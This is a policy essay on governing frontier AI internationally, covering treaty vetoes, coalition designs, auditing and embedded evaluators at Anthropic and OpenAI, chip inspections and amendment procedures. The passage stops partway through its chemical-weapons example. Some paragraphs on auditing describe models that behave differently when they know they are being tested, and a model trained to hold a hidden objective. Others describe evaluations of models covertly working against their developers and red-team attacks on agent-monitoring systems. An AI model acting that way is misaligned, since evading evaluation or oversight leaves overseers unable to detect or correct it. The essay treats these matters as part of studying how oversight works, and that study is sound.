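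Scher and colleagues would start with only the United States and China because the agreement is easier to change when fewer governments have to consent, and because these two matter most. The researchers estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next closest competitor would probably need a couple of years. The two governments could therefore gain some time on their own, but they would soon need everyone else to join.

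The draft offers other countries security and access to AI infrastructure if they join, and sanctions if they do not. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all of them to sign. They may be right, but these countries would have to follow the Council's rules without having a vote on it. One rule bars anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a well-funded university department could afford. A government whose researchers had to move their chips might reasonably object to having no vote.

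Enlarging the Council would make it more legitimate, but giving every new member a veto would slow its decisions. If each member independently has a 10% chance of objecting to a proposal, two members will both agree 81% of the time and five will all agree 59% of the time. China could also keep out Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips.

The best argument for the veto is that neither the United States nor China would join without one. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have created an international authority to control atomic energy and allowed no country to veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union, which expected to lose most votes, refused to give up its veto, and the plan failed. Other reasons for the failure included Soviet suspicion of inspections and the American plan to keep its bombs until controls were in place. Still,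 it is hard to imagine the United States or China today accepting a body in which countries friendly to the other could outvote it.

A veto also does less harm in an agreement between two rivals than in other agreements. If China blocked a finding that it had cheated, the United States could still rely on its own intelligence and leave. Scher and colleagues encourage both countries to verify compliance independently, partly for this reason.

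The veto does more damage when the rules need tightening. Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of computation. If training efficiency tripled every year, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP after two years would match one that would have needed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. The draft's restrictions on research into better algorithms should slow this progress but probably would not stop it. Either country could then loosen the limit in practice by refusing to lower it. The draft's provision for thirty-day emergency changes would not solve a problem that builds up over years.

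Diplomats have designed a procedure in which a veto helps enforce an agreement instead of blocking enforcement. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran suspended UN sanctions, but if a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later over the objections of Russia and China, which still dispute its legality. An AI agreement could similarly lower its training limit by a fixed amount each year unless both countries agreed to keep it unchanged.

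### The nuclear agency's 35 seats

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 seats, more than MIRI's council and far fewer than the General Assembly, and meets about five times a year. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced country from any region those ten leave out. In practice this fills 13 seats. All the agency's members elect the other 22 for two-year terms, with quotas for each region.

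The makeup of the IAEA's Board is a sensible compromise between power and representation. The countries with the most nuclear technology are nearly always members, and every region has a vote. The Board reviews the technical seats each year, so it could in principle replace a country that had fallen behind.

Politics affects which countries get technical seats. In 1977 the IAEA Board gave Africa's technical seat to Egypt instead of apartheid South Africa, which had a far more advanced nuclear industry. Most people would now approve of that decision, but it was political. An AI board would have similar arguments about which country ranks third after the United States and China, because the answer depends on whether one counts models, chips or researchers.

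No member of the IAEA Board has a veto. The Board decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting, and a few, such as the budget, by two-thirds. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. Under MIRI's rule, China's vote alone would have blocked the finding.

Russia and China can still use their vetoes when the Security Council considers new sanctions. The nuclear system therefore lets a majority decide whether a country broke the rules, but a few powerful states can block the punishment. This seems better for AI than a veto over everything, because a finding that a government had broken the rules would at least become public, and other countries could respond on their own.

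It is less clear that the United States and China would accept majority findings about themselves. Both have accepted majority findings by the IAEA's Board, but these are mostly about other countries, because the two are recognised nuclear-weapon states and admit the agency's inspectors only voluntarily. Under an AI agreement, they would be the main countries inspected.

The Board's size is also hard to change. In 1999 the IAEA's members agreed to expand it to 43 seats, but two-thirds of them must ratify the amendment, and it had still not taken effect 25 years later. An AI body would do better to put the number of seats in a treaty annex, which members can amend more easily than the main text.

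### A coalition that grows

Chesterman and Hall want committed states to start an international AI agency with scientific institutions, civil society and responsible companies, without waiting for a universal treaty or a deal between the two leading powers. The likely founders they list include Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states. They consider the United States and China indispensable in the long run, but would not delay the start for them.

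A coalition of volunteer governments would probably be the quickest body to create, because its members would already agree on a good deal. Its legitimacy would be limited at first, since the founders would choose themselves, and its reach would be limited too. According to the UN panel's figures, the United States and China have 90% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, so a coalition without them would cover at most 10% of that power.

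Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a different coalition in July 2026, a US-led forum of governments and technical experts. Chesterman and Hall object that Altman left out the UN. The forum would start with authority over most of the leading developers, but this would help only if the American government wanted to use that authority, and many countries would suspect it of protecting its own companies.

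The Montreal Protocol shows that a coalition can grow to include every country. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it in 1987, and every UN member has since joined. Members restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the agreement, which made staying out expensive. The treaty also could not take effect until at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it, so no country had to make sacrifices while most of the market carried on as before. However, the United States was one of the treaty's main supporters, which made building the coalition much easier than it would be for AI today.

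### China's coalition

The World AI Cooperation Organization is also a coalition, but not the one Chesterman and Hall have in mind. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. In *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, Stan (2026) counted ten African and twelve Asian countries among them, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Eight more governments signed at the end of July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam among the new signatories. 曹 and 孙 reported that China's Foreign Ministry gave the total as 38 on 9 November, three days after China's legislature approved ratification.

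According to SESEC, the organisation has a Council, which makes decisions and can admit observers, and a Secretariat, which carries out the Council's decisions. Neither is an expert panel. China's influence will depend heavily on how the Council votes. If it works by consensus, China will be able to block any decision, as will smaller members such as Togo. If it works by majority, the other members could outvote China, though they may hesitate to do so because the headquarters is in Shanghai and China is offering them help. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years.

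China Economic Review describes the organisation as an attempt to shape technology governance outside the UN. But its founding agreement endorses the purposes of the UN Charter, and Guterres attended the signing. The next day he told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The organisation is still far short of that, with 38 founders, about a fifth of the UN's membership.

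The organisation has added members quickly, but has gained almost no reach over frontier developers beyond what China already had, because no other founder has leading developers. Its agreement needs only three ratifications, so it could enter into force with China and any two others. This low threshold suits an organisation that shares training and technology, which two countries can do without waiting for the rest. It would be a poor rule for limits on frontier models, since the countries that ratified first would be bound by the limits while their competitors were not.

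### When a host of leading developers stays out

For now, the United States is the country most likely to stay out of a global body, and it also has the most leading AI developers. Offering it a better vote may not be enough to bring it in. Forethought notes that the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, failed to bring in the United States without weighted voting. In 1994, governments revised the rules to guarantee the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined, and to let small groups of countries with major interests block decisions. But the US Senate has never approved the treaty, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law, without the Authority's approval.

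A body without the United States would still have some influence over American companies. The EU's market is valuable enough that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, although Meta refused. A larger coalition could ask more of companies in return for access to its customers. But like the EU, it would have little power over models that companies never offer in its members' markets.

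Some potential members also control parts of the chip supply. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. Their governments could in theory refuse to supply a country that ignored the rules. They probably would not do this to the United States, which helps to defend them and could retaliate against their companies. The threat is more believable against a weaker country when the United States is in the coalition. The sanctions in MIRI's draft have the same limitation, because they rely on both leading powers being in the coalition that imposes them.

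A coalition could do other useful work without American consent. It could test models that are already on sale or free to download, collect reports of incidents in its own countries, and train regulators. It could also agree on limits for frontier training that would not apply until enough of the world had joined, as with the Montreal Protocol. If the condition were 90% of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers, the limits could not start without both the United States and China, because on the UN panel's figures all countries except China together have only 85%. Neither country could stop the coalition from testing models and preparing inspectors in the meantime.

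## Letting the body see what developers are doing

Any government can test a model that is on sale, like any other customer. But companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and a panel that only reads published research learns about those models even later. Suppose a developer uses a new model for three months before release, outside researchers take six months to study it and publish, and the panel's next report comes out six months after that. Governments would then be reading about a model that finished training 15 months earlier. The UN panel reported that the complexity of AI tasks was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, it would have grown about four- to thirteenfold in the meantime.

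Some of what governments need to know never appears in a journal. A company may use a model for its own research without ever releasing it, and it may tell nobody about an incident. A January 2025 note listed on METR's *Updates* page explains why testing before release is not an adequate way to manage risk, since a model can be dangerous before the public gets it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began in OpenAI's own test environment rather than with a customer.

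### What an auditor can learn at each level of access

The easiest form of access is to read what a developer publishes. An auditor can then judge whether the developer's argument is coherent, but not what the developer left out. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Most readers of the public sentence would have assumed a figure further below two, though the sentence was not false.

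Reviewers can still find many problems in a developer's safety argument by reading it carefully. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR had some private material, but many of its objections were to the reasoning. Anthropic relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

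Testing a model directly gives an auditor evidence that the developer did not produce. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, these groups examined whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers or carry out cyberattacks, among other things. Success shows that a model can do a task, but failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might have succeeded with better prompts or tools.

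Clean results are also weaker evidence about rare misbehaviour than people tend to assume. If a model misbehaves on a fraction *r* of tasks, the probability that *n* independent tests show no misbehaviour is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. After a thousand clean tests, an auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model misbehaves on fewer than about 0.3% of tasks like those tested. A company whose agents do a million such tasks a day could still have nearly 3,000 incidents daily. The calculation also doesn't hold if the model can tell a test from real work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work with OpenAI which found that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated.

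An auditor who can see inside the model may catch this. Developers can share the model's weights and internal activity, or its raw chains of thought, which are the text it writes while working through a problem. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. The experiment was small, and because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, it does not show how much the weights alone would have helped. No one can yet inspect a model's internals and certify that it has no hidden objective.

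Auditors can learn about the developer as well as the model from company records and staff. For its 2025 review of Anthropic, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Such material can show how a company trained a model, what its monitoring systems flagged and whether staff followed the safety policy. But an auditor can ask only for records it knows or suspects exist, and it has to trust that the answers are honest.

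It is harder for a developer to mislead auditors who stay on site. Auditors who work in the building for months can compare what managers promised with what engineers later did, and can ask about an incident while people still remember it. Shorter stays can also be productive. METR's list of updates includes two three-week exercises from 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outsiders attacked the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Each exercise found new vulnerabilities. However long auditors stay, they cannot rule out a secret project in another building, and they may grow fond of the people they are supposed to check.

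### The steps of an audit

An audit measures a developer against a stated standard. Most outside work on frontier models so far has been looser, and METR calls its own work "assessment" or "review". A full audit would go through eight steps:

1. Agree on the scope. An audit can cover one model or a whole company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot that covered companies, and METR designed it to be repeatable at intervals instead of waiting for product launches.
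2. Choose the standard. If nobody has decided beforehand what counts as a pass, the auditor and the developer will argue about it once they know the results.
3. Get access. In METR's pilot, each company supplied its most capable internal model or models, raw chains of thought, and private information about how it used and monitored AI.
4. Test. The auditor runs its own tests and repeats some of the developer's. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).
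5. Let the developer reply. It may correct mistakes, but readers should be able to see what changed. When Anthropic planned to revise the risk report that METR had criticised in May, METR published both its original review and an updated one, and recommended the original.
6. Redact. In March, METR (2026) examined five redactions in another Anthropic report one by one. Anthropic had labelled four of them as intellectual property, and METR found that one of the four contained none, though the passage was commercially sensitive.
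7. Publish. Some findings could help attackers. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities, which have a specific fix, from flaws in a model's behaviour. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, warns developers about the vulnerabilities before it publishes them.
8. Follow up. The auditor returns to check whether the developer fixed what was wrong.

Standards for this work are new. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. For example, it requires evaluators to have a disclosure policy, such as Transluce's. AEF-1 covers how evaluators work, so an evaluation could meet all its conditions without anyone having decided how much risk is acceptable. That decision belongs in step 2, and developers currently mostly make it themselves.

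Auditors also need a way to say how sure they are. In finance, "reasonable assurance" means the auditor concludes that the accounts are fair, while "limited assurance" means only that the auditor found nothing to suggest otherwise. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed four assurance levels for AI in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lowest, auditors make a short assessment and take much of what the company tells them on trust. A treaty between rivals would need the highest, at which auditors verify continuously and can detect deliberate deception. No developer's arrangement in 2026 comes close to that level, because a company determined to deceive its evaluators could still hide things from them.

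### METR inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, staff-like access to a developer. In September 2026 Amodei called on every frontier company to accept a team of these evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for the others. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR had started work on these terms. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would show the evidence to evaluators and let them report their conclusions.

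*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. METR publishes its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto these assessments and can require redactions only in categories defined beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but may not reveal what was redacted.

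METR's first large study under this kind of access came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

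METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

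Access made the biggest difference to METR's verdict on the August risk report. Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public version could not have reached that view with much confidence.

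METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that could help its competitors move faster. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions, and it listed in a table the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they can't check whether METR interpreted it correctly. This is a real loss because METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

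On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, saying the material was too commercially sensitive. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter of the same title, that a reason for not publishing something was no reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a private copy by 11 December.

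Byrne has the better argument in principle, but Anthropic's caution has some basis. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, and in the other they probed its systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive. An international body that held several developers' secrets would be a much more attractive target. It would do best to send a few cleared technical staff to read unredacted reports on the developer's premises, and then to say publicly whether the evidence supports the published conclusions. Governments would get a second opinion without the body keeping its own copy of the reports.

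### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, Altman responded to Amodei's pledge by promising the same employee-level access. Later that month OpenAI set out what it wanted from outside assessors, in four areas and seven principles. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each with its own task: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

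| Assessor | What it examines | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internals of models in training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its priorities within that run; a second study, of monitoring, is agreed in outline |
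| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December |

OpenAI has more control over its embedded assessment pilot than Anthropic has over METR's work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms most fully. OpenAI approves the individual staff whom Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. It sees the report before publication and can ask assessors to redact intellectual property and other private information or to delay publication. Disputes go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee, which also receives the unredacted findings, is independent of management but still part of OpenAI.

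Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from office gossip, but it also keeps an engineer's private doubts from the public unless OpenAI confirms them or Apollo finds other evidence for them. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

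The most damaging restriction bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce will have access to at least one. Published research misses these models, so outside access to them is especially valuable. The Foundation's committee will learn what Transluce found, but governments might not.

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), AI safety researchers said the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept Altman's pledge, but is glad that it chose credible partners without being forced to. He adds that Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. The pilots may lead to something better, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027.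 Until then, Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected Transluce's conclusions. Any international body should insist on this disclosure, which puts little burden on OpenAI.

### Would a rival believe them?

These arrangements do not answer Landemore and Tang's objection that evaluators engaged by the companies could not reassure a rival government. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot check even Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify people with such ties. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted METR.

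There is some evidence that METR is independent of the companies it assesses. Donations fund it, and by its own account it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could keep operating if it lost a company's goodwill. It has a published conflict-of-interest policy, although it accepts free model use from the companies. It also contradicted Anthropic in public in May, over weak evidence, and in November, over the warning threshold. The November finding is not very strong evidence of independence, because Amodei had already named AI-accelerated research as his main concern two months earlier.

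Audits can be much more accurate when the company being audited doesn't hire the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. In a sample of nearly 500 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random to about half, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. An international body could do the same for AI by collecting fees from all frontier developers and assigning evaluators itself. Judgements about a model's goals are harder to recheck than smokestack readings, but the main problem in Gujarat was the auditors' incentives, and AI evaluators could face the same incentives.

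That would deal with dependence on a company, but it would not satisfy a rival government that distrusts the company's whole country. China has little reason to believe an American nonprofit funded by American donations, however honest it is. In arms control, rivals usually solve this by sending their own inspectors. The New START treaty let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. But counting the warheads on a missile reveals little about how to build one, whereas a Chinese inspector with METR's access to Anthropic would see much of what a Chinese developer most wants to know. Inspectors from a rival country will therefore have to check narrower facts than an embedded evaluator does.

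### How treaty inspectors check narrower facts

Each country declares its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors measure samples, attach seals and install cameras to check that none has gone missing. They try to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, which they take to be 8 kg of plutonium, before anyone could build the bomb. For plutonium that is ready to use, this means within about a month.

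Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at one of the same sites. The agency had checked whether Iraq's declaration was correct, but not whether it was complete. Since 1997 countries have been able to accept an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to other places, usually at 24 hours' notice. An AI body that inspected only the training runs developers declared would likewise fail to check whether they had declared them all.

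The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by letting any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, which the other country has no right to refuse. The executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The host can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by covering equipment, removing papers and logging off computers, but it then has to make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying. This procedure, called managed access, is a good model for inspecting AI companies.

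In the treaty's first 28 years, however, no country requested a challenge inspection. Governments may have feared retaliation, or embarrassment if the inspectors found nothing. The threat of inspection may still have deterred some cheating, though nobody can measure that. An AI treaty could avoid these political risks by having the technical staff carry out a fixed number of short-notice inspections every year, some at random, so that being inspected would not imply suspicion.

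The MIRI draft applies these ideas to chips. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers, so Scher and colleagues would have governments locate existing chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, and track new ones from the factory. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices could report whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one, which would reduce the need for visits. The draft would enforce its limits on research through interviews and whistleblowers, which are much weaker tools.

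Inspectors would need to be at data centres all the time. Suppose an H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A data centre with 100,000 of them could complete a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. Monthly visits, which are fast enough for plutonium, would be too slow. So would a challenge inspection on the chemical weapons timetable, under which the host can keep inspectors outside the site for up to four and a half days after they arrive in the country.

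The same calculation gives more support to the draft's rule for small clusters. Sixteen chips, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about a week to pass 10²² FLOP, the level at which a run needs approval. Inspectors could probably catch large runs but would miss many small ones. They might also struggle to tell training from ordinary use, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time producing answers, just as it does for customers.

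Chip inspectors could tell a rival that nobody was training a model above the limit, without learning how anyone's models worked. But it would take embedded evaluators to check whether a permitted model deceives its users or whether a company ignores its own safety policy. A body that governs both the pace and the safety of development would need both kinds of inspector, with separate access rules.

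### Signs of a hollow audit

In January 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. Four months earlier, the German company TÜV SÜD had certified the dam as stable after a nominally independent inspection. Its engineers knew the safety margin they had calculated was below what experts recommended, and their emails showed they felt under pressure from Vale, the mining company that was paying them. Brazilian prosecutors say Vale had replaced an earlier auditor who would not certify the dam.

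An AI audit could be equally hollow, and some of the signs would be visible from outside:

- The developer chooses the auditor and can end its access after an unwelcome finding. This is true of every embedded arrangement described above.
- Only released models appear in the public report.
- The developer wrote the standard, or changed it after seeing the results.
- The auditor reports that it found no problems but does not say how many tests it ran, or what it asked to see and was refused.
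- Readers can't tell where the redactions are, or whether the conclusions depend on them. METR's November report passes this test despite the amount that Anthropic removed.
- The auditor found faults, and a year later nobody has checked whether the developer fixed them.

An auditor with none of these faults may still not be good enough. The body can test this as Marks and colleagues did, by giving auditors a model with a deliberately planted flaw and seeing how many find it.

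## Writing rules that can change without a new treaty or law

Auditors check a developer against a written standard, and a standard for AI will go out of date quickly. If governments put the standard in the main text of a treaty, they may be unable to update it, just as the IAEA's members have been unable to enlarge their Board.

Treaty drafters usually separate lasting duties from details that should change. The main text contains the duties, such as letting inspectors see any training run that could produce a dangerous model. An annex contains lists and numbers, such as the amount of computation that makes a run subject to inspection. Another provision specifies which body may change the annex and how. Legislatures do much the same when they pass a law and leave the details to an agency.

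The provision for changing the rules is the hardest to write. Its drafters have to decide who can propose a change, who can block it, and whether a government that stays silent counts as agreeing. The rule on silence matters a lot because most governments never respond to most technical changes.

### Adjusting the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol lists chemicals that damage the ozone layer and sets a timetable for phasing out each one. Under Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), governments can change the timetable through an "adjustment":

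1. Expert panels assess the science, the technology and the costs.
2. One or more governments propose a change, and the secretariat sends it to every party at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting.
4. The change binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after they receive official notice. No country has to ratify it.

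In 2007 governments used this procedure to phase out HCFCs sooner. These chemicals had replaced more harmful ones in fridges and air conditioners. *Recent International Developments in Saving the Ozone Layer*, a page by the US Environmental Protection Agency, lists six proposals from governments as different as the United States, Mauritania and Micronesia. At a meeting that ended on 21 September, the parties agreed that developed countries would have to stop using HCFCs by 2020 and developing countries by 2030, ten years earlier than before, with small exceptions for servicing old equipment. The new timetable took effect on 14 May 2008, according to the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Ajustes al Protocolo de Montreal* (2009). The change took about 14 months, including the six months' notice.

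Adjustments work only for chemicals already on the list. To add a new one, governments need a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In October 2016, they agreed to add HFCs, another group of refrigerants. The amendment entered into force on 1 January 2019 (UK government, *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, 2024), but the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

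An AI treaty could run into the same limit. Suppose its annex capped training computation, and developers then found that a smaller model could gain dangerous abilities by computing for longer when it answers. Governments could adjust the training cap within months, but a cap on computation during use would be a new kind of rule and might need ratification. Drafters could avoid this by listing several measures from the start and setting some limits so high that they affect nobody yet.

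### Tacit acceptance in shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, used to need formal acceptance from two-thirds of a convention's parties before an amendment took effect. According to IMO's *Conventions*, none of the amendments that governments adopted between 1966 and 1973 to the 1960 convention on safety at sea got enough acceptances. Many governments had probably just not got round to accepting them.

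The 1974 version of the convention, known as SOLAS, treats silence as consent, a rule called tacit acceptance. Once two-thirds of the governments voting have adopted an amendment to the technical annex, it takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage, object beforehand. Amendments now usually take effect within 18 to 24 months. A government that objects in time is not bound even if the amendment takes effect, but its ships may have trouble entering foreign ports.

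IMO used tacit acceptance to bring in security rules for ships and ports after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its Assembly ordered a review that November, and governments adopted the rules on 12 December 2002. IMO's *Conference resolution 1 and related amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (2002) set a deadline of 1 January 2004 for objections. The rules took effect on 1 July 2004, 31 months after the review began. That is quick for a treaty that now has well over 100 parties, but it would be slow for AI, since several generations of frontier models can come out in that time.

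Tacit acceptance has been less successful with a more contentious change. In April 2025 IMO's members approved a draft "Net-Zero Framework" that would set a standard for ships' fuel and put a price on their emissions. They planned to adopt it that October as an amendment to an annex of MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships. At the October meeting, several governments proposed requiring explicit acceptance instead. The rules would then have taken effect only after two-thirds of the parties, with at least half of the world's tonnage, formally accepted them, according to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt net zero framework*.

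BIMCO, an association of shipping companies, explains in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that the choice of procedure mattered because the draft contained fixed dates that assumed tacit acceptance, so under the explicit procedure some duties might have started before the rules were in force. Governments never voted on which procedure to use. Instead, they voted 57 to 49 to postpone the meeting for a year, Lamart, Nicholls and Campbell report.

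The framework never came back for adoption. A meeting that ended on 4 December 2026 agreed only on an outline for a new text, which would take effect in 2029, two years later than first planned (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026). The new text weakens the measures that governments approved in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026).

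Tacit acceptance saves time after governments adopt a change, but it doesn't help get the change adopted. BIMCO points out that amendments to MARPOL are usually uncontroversial, which may be why the procedure worked smoothly for decades. When a change could have cost some countries a lot of money, its opponents challenged the procedure as well as the content. An AI body should expect the same reaction if it tries to use an annex to sharply lower the limit on training.

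Choosing what to count would also be difficult. If an AI treaty replaced tonnage with computing power, the United States could block any change alone, because it has well over half of the computing power in the leading AI supercomputers. If the treaty counted only governments, a third of them could block a change that both the United States and China wanted.

### Adding Novichok to the chemical weapons list

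The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. Its Annex on Chemicals lists substances that countries must also declare and open to inspection. The original list left out Novichoks, a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. Western governments knew about them by the 1990s, but *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that these governments did not want to reveal their intelligence sources or draw attention to a new type of weapon.

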